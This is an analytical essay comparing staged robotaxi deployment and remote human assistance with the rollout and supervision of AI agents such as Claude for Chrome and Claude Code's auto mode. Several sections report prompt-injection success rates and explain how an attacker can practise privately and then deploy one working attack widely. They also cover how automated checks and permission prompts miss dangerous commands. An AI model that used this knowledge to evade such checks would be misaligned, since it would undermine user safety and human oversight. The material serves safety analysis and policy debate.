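After weighing the twelve criteria, Waymo's Safety Board can attach conditions to its approval. Favarò and colleagues list four controls that it can use.

**Conditions.** Waymo decides which parts of the operating domain the release covers, and may leave out dense fog, for example.

Waymo releases the new version to part of the fleet first and then to the rest in each city, on a schedule it writes in advance for that release. Staff watch the first cars more closely than usual to see whether they perform as predicted in the review.

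**A mileage cap.** Waymo sets the maximum distance that the fleet may drive.

It then splits that mileage among cities. Two cities may both be within the approved limits for rain, but one may get far more of it.

Favarò and colleagues don't publish actual caps, so this example is invented. Suppose reviewers expect a new version to cause one injury crash per million miles but can't rule out five. The fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and staff would need a week to notice a problem.

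| First week | Expected injury crashes if the prediction is right | Expected injury crashes at the worst plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cars get the new version, 4 million miles | 4 | 20 |
| Cap of 200,000 miles on the new version | 0.2 | 1 |

The cap keeps expected harm to one injury crash even if the reviewers were too optimistic by a factor of five:

200,000 miles × 5 crashes per 1,000,000 miles = 1 crash

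To choose the cap, reviewers only need a rate that they are confident the true one won't exceed.

A week under the cap is much less useful for finding out which rate is right. If the version's injury crash rate is as predicted, it has an 82% chance of driving 200,000 miles without an injury crash. If the rate is five times the prediction, the chance is still 37%. A week without an injury crash is therefore only weak evidence that the version is safe.

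Staff learn more from events that happen often. If the old version makes two improper stops per 10,000 miles, they should see about 40 in the capped week, or about 80 if the new version makes them twice as often. Chance alone would hardly ever cause a difference that large. The company can then hold the new version back well before anyone is hurt, provided that improper stops become more common when crashes do, which is likely for only some faults.

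The company can lower the expected harm further by driving fewer of the miles where the risk may be higher. Suppose the worst rate is plausible only in a rainy city, because the cars have less experience there. An even split of the 200,000 miles between that city and a dry one gives 0.6 expected injury crashes in the worst case. If the rainy city gets 50,000 miles and the dry one 150,000, the figure falls to 0.4. Giving the rainy city none would lower it to 0.2, but the company would then learn nothing about how the cars perform in rain.

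### Canary releases and the CrowdStrike update

Software companies used gradual rollouts long before robotaxi companies did. One such rollout is called a "canary release", after the canaries that miners carried underground to warn them of poisonous gas. In a typical release, a company sends an update to 1% of its users' machines and leaves the others on the old version. A program compares the two groups for crashes, errors and slow responses. If the new version does no worse after a few hours or days, the company expands the release to 10%, then half, then everyone. Otherwise, the program automatically stops the rollout.

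The machines in the first group should be a random sample. If the company picks volunteers, it may get people with new computers and miss a fault that affects only old ones. A sample of 1% will also miss very rare faults, which is one reason to continue in several steps.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, showed in July 2024 what can happen without these steps. Its Falcon software looks for attacks on computers from inside the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, where a program's failure crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon gradually, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But several times a day, it also sent small data files describing newly observed attacks to every customer at once.

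Early on July 19, CrowdStrike sent one of these files to Windows machines around the world. According to the company's analysis, the file relied on 21 pieces of input, but the program on the machines supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing one from memory it wasn't allowed to access, and Windows crashed. A separate fault in CrowdStrike's checking tool had let the file through.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate, less than 1% of all Windows computers but many of them in airlines, hospitals and banks. Withdrawing the file didn't fix most of them, because they crashed each time they started and couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction. Staff had to go to each computer and delete the file by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

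A canary release would almost certainly have caught this fault, since the machines crashed as soon as they read the file. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have failed. That would still have been a serious incident, but the other 8.4 million would have kept running.

CrowdStrike had good reason to hurry, because attackers can exploit a new weakness within hours and any delay leaves customers exposed. Even so, a first stage of 20 minutes would have been enough in this case. The company has since introduced staged rollouts for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

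Software agents have equivalents of those small files. Developers can change an agent's standing instructions, a classifier's settings or a tool's description without touching the model, and any of these changes can alter what the agent does for every user within minutes. A developer that stages its new models but sends out such changes to everyone at once has the same gap in its release process that CrowdStrike had.

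### Claude for Chrome

An agent's first users are usually the developer's own staff. Anthropic's employees used early versions of Claude for Chrome to manage calendars, schedule meetings, draft emails, file routine expense reports and test new website features. OpenAI's employees also use new models in their daily work before customers get them.

The public stages began in August 2025 and took 16 weeks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), which use the product's later name, record what changed at each stage.

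| Date in 2025 | Who gained access | What Anthropic added at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| August 26 | 1,000 subscribers to Max, the most expensive individual plan | The first version |
| September 16 | Max users, up to 10,000 in all | Longer tasks that continue while the user looks at another tab |
| September 29 | The rest of the Max waiting list | A new default model; work across several tabs |
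| November 24 | All Max subscribers, as a beta | Scheduled tasks; approval of a whole plan at once; a choice of three models |
| December 18 | All paid plans, still as a beta | Workflows that the user records and Claude repeats; lists of allowed and blocked sites for companies |

The December step is the latest expansion of access in those notes. It left the subscription price as the main barrier to getting the extension.

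At almost every step, Anthropic gave the agent more powers as well as more users. The agent released to 10,000 users in September could work for longer than the one the first 1,000 had tried. In October, Anthropic changed the default model between two stages. In November, users could approve a plan and let the agent carry it out without further prompts. Anthropic later continued this move towards less supervision with auto mode in its coding agent, Claude Code. Each group was therefore testing something partly new, so a good result from one stage was weaker evidence for the next. Waymo would need a new review for a change of that size. Anthropic may have held one, but the notes mention only features.

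In its launch announcement, Anthropic disclosed the extension's main danger, prompt injection. It reported that in pre-launch tests of 123 cases covering 29 scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four kinds of attack that only browser agents face, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero.

Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the risk. Anthropic measured that rate in an autonomous mode that it didn't recommend, in which the agent acts without asking for most approvals. By default, users had to approve each site and confirm high-risk actions such as purchases. Anthropic also blocked some categories of site, including financial services, and asked for testers whose work was neither safety-critical nor sensitive. These limits correspond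 to the first of Waymo's controls, the choice of conditions. They don't fully answer Willison, because the confirmations still depend on users' judgment.

Anthropic wanted to get the attack rates "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available, but set no figure. Three weeks later, it increased the number of users tenfold. The September release notes give no attack rates, so a reader can't tell how far they had fallen by then.

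New results came in November from an automated attacker that Anthropic built. It combined many methods and had 100 attempts at each test environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards from the August launch | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
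| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Anthropic first released the extension with Sonnet 4 and the old safeguards, and that version let through 10.7% of these attacks. With Opus 4.5 and the new safeguards, the extension let through 1.4%. Most of the improvement came from the new safeguards, which would have lowered the rate to 2.0% even with Sonnet 4.

The August and November tests used different attacks, and the November test was harder, so the two sets of figures don't show a fall from 23.6% to 1.4%. With the same model running, the old safeguards cut successful attacks by more than half in August but by less than a quarter in November. A success rate describes a defence only against the attacks tested, and real attackers will use others.

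Anthropic itself says that a rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk". A short calculation shows why. If each attack has a 1.4% chance of success and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51

or about 51%. For someone who chooses Haiku 4.5, at 2.4% per attack, it is about 70%. With the original version's 10.7%, it would be over 99%.

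Real attacks are not independent. If the agent resists one attack, it will probably resist another like it, so 50 near-copies are less dangerous than the formula implies. For the same reason, an attack that succeeds against one user may also work against many others.

### Why a small pilot can mislead

A pilot works best for finding faults that don't depend on anyone's intentions. If Claude for Chrome misread one calendar in 500 among its first 1,000 users, it would probably misread about one in 500 among the next million, as long as they used it in similar ways. A canary release depends on the same reasoning.

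A pilot is a poor guide to how an agent will withstand attacks after wider release, because few attackers will bother with a product that has 1,000 users. If the pilot sees ten attacks, each with an 11.2% chance of success, there is a 30% chance that all ten fail and the developer records no successful attacks.

Once the product is on general sale, an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on his own account, where his failures harm nobody and appear in no incident report. When he finds an attack that works, he uses only that one, on as many people as he can reach. His average success rate over all attempts might be 1.4%, while the attack he finally uses could succeed close to 100% of the time until the developer blocks it. The problem is worse because the 1.4% comes from an automated attacker, and Anthropic found that human experts consistently beat automated systems at discovering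 creative attacks.

A pilot is still worth running because it shows how people use the agent, how often the safeguards block harmless pages, and whether users read the prompts or just click through them. Evidence about attacks has to come from elsewhere, mainly from skilled testers who try to break the agent with the same access and patience a criminal would have. The developer also needs limits that hold when an attack succeeds, such as a block on banking sites, and should loosen those more slowly than any others.

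### Other agents, and models for vetted users

OpenAI used subscription price to limit early access to its agents. On January 23, 2025, it released Operator, an agent that used a browser on OpenAI's servers, to American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. On July 17, it built Operator's abilities into ChatGPT agent, which it also offered to subscribers paying $20 a month. Google began more narrowly, giving its browser agent, Project Mariner, to a group of trusted testers in December 2024. It extended access to American subscribers on its $250-a-month plan in May 2025.

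A high price keeps the number of users down, but it doesn't set a fixed limit or select people who are good at supervising an agent. Anthropic capped its first stage at 1,000 users, which gave it firmer control over total exposure.

ChatGPT agent launched with usage limits closer to Waymo's mileage cap. Subscribers to the $200 plan could send it 400 messages a month, and those on the $20 plan could send 40. The limits probably had as much to do with computing costs as with safety. They applied to each person, so total use could still grow with every new subscriber. Waymo caps the mileage of its whole fleet, and a developer could similarly cap the total number of tasks across all users, since its servers already count them.

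Developers sometimes release a powerful model only to users they have vetted. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, to around 50 organisations that make or maintain widely used programs. CrowdStrike was one of them. OpenAI did something similar in June with its limited preview of GPT-5.6.

Such a stage is mainly meant to give defenders time. A robotaxi company starts small because it isn't sure how well the car drives, but Anthropic already knew that Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws. It wanted the software's owners to fix them before others had an equally good tool. Vetting also makes it harder for attackers to practise, because they can't just buy access.

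For the same reason, vetted users reveal little about how the public will behave. Engineers at a security company won't try to defraud pensioners with the model, and they will probably notice if it does something odd. Moving from vetted users to general sale therefore adds a danger that the earlier stage was designed to keep out, as Agility will do when it removes the barrier around Digit.

The head start also lasts only until other developers catch up. Suppose the vetted organisations need six months to repair the most important flaws, and a rival puts an equally capable model on sale after four. For the last two months, attackers can use the rival's model while some of the flaws are still open, however carefully the first developer chose its users.

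## Keeping a person ready to help

Even if a company chooses its first users carefully, its system will sometimes encounter a situation it can't handle. A parade may close a street on a car's route, or a website may change the payment page an agent uses. Companies keep people ready to help in three ways, which news reports often confuse.

| | Safety driver | Remote assistance | Teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|
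| Where the person sits | In the driver's seat | In an office, perhaps abroad | In an office |
| Who drives during the help | The person | The car | The person |
| How soon the person must react | At once | Within seconds, or longer if the car has stopped somewhere safe | At once, over a wireless link |

Remote assistants work somewhat like the dispatchers who advise truck drivers. Interiano (2026) made this comparison for Aurora's driverless trucks in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a letter to the US senator Edward Markey. When a Waymo car's software is uncertain about something, the car sends a question, such as whether the cabin is clean or how to get around an obstacle, and an available assistant with the right training answers it. The assistant doesn't watch the car before or afterwards. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, an answer takes seconds on average, and the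 car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

Tesla also allows teleoperation, as a last resort. According to Tesla's reply, a remote employee can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The low limit makes sense because the employee sees the picture after a short delay. If the delay is 0.3 seconds, the car travels 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph.

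Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that comes close to it. To get a stopped car off a fast road, a remote employee can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph at a fixed steering angle. When Waymo wrote to Markey in February 2026, it had used the tool only in training.

### When nobody answers

A remote assistant may be busy, or the connection may fail, so the vehicle needs a plan that doesn't depend on a reply. Aurora's trucks should pull safely off the freeway. Waymo's cars should keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional, another robotaxi developer, leaves its car in a minimal risk condition if remote staff can't solve the problem, and may send someone to the scene.

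These plans are clearest for a lost connection, which a car can detect. A slow answer is harder to plan for, because the car can't predict whether the reply will come in five seconds or five minutes. It may wait in a traffic lane for an answer that seems about to arrive.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith argues that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. Under the industry's levels of automation, a level 4 car never needs a person to take over within its operating domain, while a level 3 car sometimes does. Smith thinks a car that simply pauses in moving traffic, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3.

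California hasn't set that minimum. The final text of the state DMV's testing rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. A car could meet that definition while blocking a fire engine. A stricter definition could require the car to leave the traffic lane whenever it can, and to start doing so if no one answers within a set time.

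### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff. He published the results on March 31 in his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven declined to say how often remote staff intervene.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Explanation for giving no intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
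| Aurora | Not given | The rate varies, and operational details are proprietary |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | The rate changes quickly, isn't comparable between companies and is confidential |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it | None in its letter |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Details could compromise security, privacy or business secrets |
| Tesla | Not given | Trade secrets |
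| Waymo | 150 milliseconds to US staff, 250 to staff abroad | Trade secrets; the raw number says little about how well the car drives |
| Zoox | Only a worst case, 333 milliseconds | None in its letter |

May Mobility and Waymo have a reasonable objection to raw counts of requests. A company whose cars often request confirmation may look worse than one whose cars proceed when uncertain, even if the first company's cars are safer. But companies could publish the number of answers that changed what the car did, per 1,000 miles and by type of question. Waymo already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

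The number would still need some interpretation. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo noted that it can't always tell whether a stopped car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews the event. But an expert review of a random sample would be enough for a useful estimate.

Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. The drop suggests that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but it doesn't show that they need less help overall, because other kinds of request may have increased.

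Markey's office considers the delays a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That is a good reason to worry about Tesla, which allows remote driving and gave no figure for its delays. Delay matters less for remote assistance. If an assistant takes ten seconds to look at a scene and reply, an extra tenth of a second on the connection makes little difference, and the car has to check that the answer still fits the scene either way.

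About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey objects that a foreign licence doesn't show knowledge of American road rules. Waymo replies that it trains these staff in the local rules and gives the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, to a team in the United States. Markey announced that he had asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance and was preparing a bill with standards for location, delay, qualifications and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

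### California's rules for remote staff

California's new rules focus more on training than on where staff work. Assistants may answer only the types of request their company has trained and certified them to handle. They must hold a valid driving licence, and according to the California State Assembly, the DMV has confirmed that a foreign one counts. Remote drivers must meet stricter conditions, including having a state permit and having held a licence for three years.

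The company must also explain to the DMV how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants to have on duty. Its safety case must include the average and maximum delays on the connection. Since July 1, 2026, a company applying for a permit to test driverless cars under 10,001 pounds must certify that it answers emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds. Once it receives an official order to keep cars away from an emergency, it must direct its fleet to comply within two minutes.

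The testing rules set no minimum number of assistants. That is reasonable, because a car that requests help once a day needs far less staff than one that requests it every ten minutes. But the DMV therefore has to judge whether a company would have enough assistants on a day when unusually many cars need help, as had already happened in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars are meant to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers do, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But sometimes a car first asked a remote assistant to confirm its choice, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a surge of these requests created a backlog. Cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed.

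The State Assembly counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, about one for every four or five dark signals the fleet crossed, though ordinary gridlock may have caused some. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. One stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the one at the substation.

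The emergency line was also overloaded. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and once waited 53 minutes on hold. Eventually the mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive and demanded that the company take its cars off the streets. Waymo paused the service, had the cars park and brought them back to their depots in groups.

In January, Waymo told state regulators that its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). That is compatible with the city's count of at least three, but even a few blocked ambulances or fire engines can do a lot of harm. In March, Waymo's representatives did not tell city supervisors how many remote staff it had for each car, even though the company had published its numbers of remote staff and cars two weeks earlier.

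Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". A driving test could have missed the problem, because one Waymo car at one dark signal might have sent its question, received an answer in a few seconds and passed.

### Why the queue grew

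According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo has said only that an answer takes "a matter of seconds", so suppose each request occupies an assistant for 30 seconds.

70 assistants × 2 requests a minute = 140 requests a minute

3,000 cars ÷ 140 requests a minute ≈ 21 minutes

If each car requests help more often than about once every 21 minutes, requests arrive faster than the staff can clear them. This estimate of capacity is generous because the 70 staff include the specialist team that deals with collisions and the police. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November 2026. With the same staff, the limit would be one request per car every 32 minutes. Waymo would need about 105 assistants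 to restore the 21-minute limit, unless its cars now request help less often.

On an ordinary day, 70 assistants could be more than enough. If each of the 3,000 cars asks one question an hour, the assistants get 50 requests a minute on average. The requests are spread out over time because one car's blocked driveway is unrelated to another's confusing road sign. The assistants would get more than 75 requests in only about one minute every two days, and would practically never get 140. After months of such data, a manager could reasonably conclude that the company had too many assistants.

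In a blackout, hundreds of cars need the same kind of help at once, so the usual averages no longer apply. Suppose 1,000 cars are in the dark part of a city, and the staff can answer 100 of their requests a minute while also serving other cities. Each car then gets an answer every 10 minutes on average. If it can drive for 2 minutes before it needs help again, it spends the other 8 minutes waiting.

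Doubling the number of answers would cut the wait to 3 minutes, but reducing the number of requests would work better. If the cars crossed four out of five of those signals without requesting confirmation, they would drive for 10 minutes between requests and the queue would nearly disappear. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the blackout, it took a similar approach to reducing them and began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively.

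The change removes some human checks at intersections where a mistake could cause a crash. To judge whether that is safe, outsiders would need to know how often an assistant's answer had changed a car's decision at a dark signal. Markey asked how often this happened in general, and Waymo declined to say.

Poor handling of the queue can make delays even longer. Discussing the blackout, Smith speculates that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests may be inadequate. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. If the car at the front of a line is tenth in the queue for help, answering the cars behind it first won't get them moving. Staff need to see the whole street so they can free the front car first.

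Waymo can shift work between its four remote centres if one fails, but that doesn't help when all the centres are busy. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a more useful measure for a surge. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available when they are overloaded. That keeps new trips from adding to the queue, but the cars already on the road still need somewhere to stop.

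An earthquake could be worse than a blackout, because it might also bring down the mobile networks. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a company fails to respond well to a blackout, regulators should require proof that it could handle an earthquake. A company could supply part of that proof with a drill that simulates traffic signals going out for the whole fleet and half the fleet's connections failing, then measures how many cars get out of the traffic lanes within five minutes.

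### The school bus in Austin

Cars waited for answers during the blackout, but a car in Austin, Texas, quickly got a wrong one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on a road like this one. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped and sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

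The car had done the right thing until it received help. All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is probably sound for some kinds of advice. If an assistant suggests a path that crosses a cyclist's, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. But a car requests help with whether a bus has its signals on because it can't determine this with confidence, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

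A company could handle questions differently when an error could be fatal. If a wrong "yes" would delay the car by a minute but a wrong "no" could kill a child, the car should need more evidence for a "no". It could ask two assistants and go only if both answer "no", or wait until the bus moves off. Asking a second assistant would take more staff time, but only for a small share of questions.

The assistant in this case was in Michigan, so it gives little support to Markey's concern about overseas staff. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and don't yet explain the mistake. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo measures its assistants partly on how quickly they handle requests, and investigators should check whether that encourages hasty answers, especially when a queue builds up.

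Remote staff were only part of Waymo's problem with school buses. Its cars had illegally passed buses in Texas at least 19 times before it issued a recall in December, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall covered the software of 3,067 vehicles. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on March 25, after the January case.

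Remote assistance worked better after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California. The car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and the student reported minor injuries. No remote assistant could have reacted in time to prevent the collision, but according to the NTSB, one called 911 and later guided the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

### When the user is the fallback

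A software agent usually asks its own user for help. This scales better than Waymo's arrangement, because each new user is another person who can answer questions. If a popular website changed overnight and confused a million agents, each agent's user could help it. But the users are untrained and busy with something else.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since a perfect supervisor would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, so they do push back when the question seems worth their attention.

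Other figures suggest that many people want the prompts to stop. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them altogether. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. A company that relies on permission prompts may therefore have much less supervision than it thinks.

Anthropic chose to take most of these decisions away from users. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, in which an automated check approves or blocks the agent's actions. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. Users can still choose another mode, and Anthropic recommends that they review risky changes to live systems themselves.

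Its main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 | Share |
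|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 | 89% |

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They also added very little to auto mode, the automated check. Only six of the commands they stopped had got past it, so the two together would have caught 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%.

Auto mode probably leads people to give the agent more work, which exposes them to more dangerous commands. In this experiment, it let through 11% of dangerous commands, while the testers let through 86%. Users would have to face nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel that improvement. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete only about 25% more code changes.

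The testers in the experiment were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. Real users may be more careful with their own projects. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The gap is so large that neither factor is likely to reverse the result, but the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary work.

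Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Two outside organisations worked with Anthropic to test auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it on artificial examples of harmful behaviour, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts on each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That result is little evidence of how well the check itself works, because such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models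 even without the check.

These tests are useful, but Anthropic selected the comparison, paid for the main experiment and published the results. The findings would be much more convincing if independent researchers repeated the tests, particularly with experienced programmers working on their own projects. The 13.6% result supports Willison's doubts about relying on ordinary users to supervise agents, but it doesn't resolve his broader doubts about whether such agents can be safe, because the check still misses one dangerous command in nine.

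An automated check also brings back the problem of shared failures. When one user carelessly approves a bad command, the damage usually stays with that user, but a blind spot in an automated check affects every customer, and an attacker who finds it can use it on all of them. Firm limits, such as the bank's cap on the workshop's invoice agent, are therefore still necessary.

If auto mode keeps blocking the agent's actions, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then the user may have been away for an hour, and has to judge an unusual request without having followed the work that led to it.

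### A trained helper, and who would pay

Software agents need a safe way to stop as much as cars do, and it is often easier to provide. An agent that gets no answer should finish or undo its current step, save its work, release any accounts or files it has locked and tell the user what remains. It should never treat silence as approval. Waiting overnight usually does little harm, whereas a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance within minutes. For jobs that need a deadline, such as moving a company's live database, the agent should get its approvals before it starts.

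A trained helper could answer the questions that an automated check can't settle. The helper would know the common kinds of fraud and damaging error, wouldn't be eager to finish the task, and could take breaks before answering too many prompts in a day. A developer or firm that set up a team of these helpers would face the same staffing problem as Waymo. It would need to plan for outages that make every agent ask for help at once, and to slow down or pause new tasks when the queue got too long.

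Waymo can afford its assistants because it spreads them over many rides. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides in that time, an average of less than two minutes of an assistant's time per ride. If an assistant costs $30 an hour, remote assistance adds about 90 cents to each ride, and probably less because half the staff are in the Philippines.

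At the same $30 an hour, having a helper answer every permission prompt would be far too expensive. If each prompt took 30 seconds, someone who gets 100 prompts a day would need 50 minutes of a helper's time. That would cost $25 a day, more than a month of a $20 subscription.

The cost of a human helper looks more manageable when an automated check runs first. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, the check blocks something in about 10% of sessions. Suppose a user runs 100 sessions a month, ten of them produce one question for a helper, and each question takes three minutes because the helper has to understand the task first. The helper would spend half an hour a month on that user, at a cost of $15. That is most of a $20 subscription, but very little next to a programmer's salary.

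Employers are therefore the most likely to pay. A large company already has security and IT staff who know its systems and are allowed to see its data. A small firm like the workshop could share a helper with other firms through its IT supplier, much as shops share the staff of an alarm company. For payments, banks also have a reason to contribute, because they already check suspicious transfers and bear some fraud losses.

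Developers could include a helper in their most expensive plans. Customers would then have to let a stranger read their code or email, and NEO's remote operators already raise a similar privacy problem in people's homes. Developers would also want short calls and satisfied customers, which might push helpers towards saying yes. They should at least judge helpers by how many dangerous actions they catch, using planted examples like those in Anthropic's experiment.

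Nobody has an obvious reason to pay for a person to be ready to help users on free or cheap plans. Those users also tend to have no IT department to repair the damage. Developers could instead give their agents narrower permissions, with no access to payments, and make every change reversible, so that a wrong answer from the user would do less damage.

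## Counting interventions and reporting incidents

Each time a person stops or corrects a system, the company gets a record of something the system couldn't do alone. For more than a decade, California published such records for self-driving cars under test, and critics and reporters used them to rank the companies. The state dropped the reporting requirement in April 2026. Its reasons matter for software agents too, because their developers have started to publish similar counts.

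### Miles per disengagement

Under the old rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, companies had to report every disengagement, meaning each time the automated mode switched off because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control at once. Once a year they described the road and the cause of each disengagement in plain language, and stated whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. They also listed each car's autonomous miles for each month.

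The rule didn't ask for a rate, but anyone could work one out:

miles per disengagement = autonomous test miles ÷ reported disengagements

Nuro reported 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, or one every 646 miles. In 2024 it reported 103 in 210,544 miles, or one every 2,044. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog compared Nuro with two competitors.

| Company | Test miles, 2025 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
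|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* argued from these figures that Nuro wasn't ready to supply Uber's robotaxis. The headline claimed that Nuro's cars couldn't go 700 miles without human intervention. This is a misreading, because the 700 miles is an average. If disengagements came at random, about a third of the gaps between them would be longer than 700 miles.

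The drop in Nuro's rate is far too large to be chance. Its software may have got worse, but the rate would also fall if Nuro had moved its tests to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner.

Companies also had a lot of freedom over what to count. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles and each have 100 driver takeovers. One reports all 100 and gets a rate of 1,000 miles per reported takeover. The other decides that 80 were only precautions, reports the remaining 20, and gets a rate of 5,000.

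A driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble, rather than waiting to see whether the car will recover, worsens the company's intervention rate. A company that cared about its ranking therefore had a reason to want less cautious drivers. It also had a reason to test on easy roads, although the purpose of testing is to find situations the car handles badly.

The measure also left out the driving that affected the most people. Companies didn't have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, so Waymo's paid driverless rides never appeared. This omission could also distort the trend. When a company's cars are good enough for a city, most of its driving there moves into the paid service. The test fleet then spends more of its time on new software and unfamiliar places, so it may drive fewer miles per disengagement even while the service improves.

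The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which announced the last set of reports in February, states that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Ranking companies by the table above would make Zoox's cars three times as good as Waymo's, although Waymo ran a much larger driverless service.

### What California counts now

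The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had argued that drivers often switch the system off for routine reasons, and the department accepted this. The new rules replace the single count of disengagements with several counts.

| Measure | What a company must report | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
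| Takeover after a system failure | A driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Tests with a safety driver; deployed cars that rely on a driver as backup |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it | Driverless tests and driverless services |
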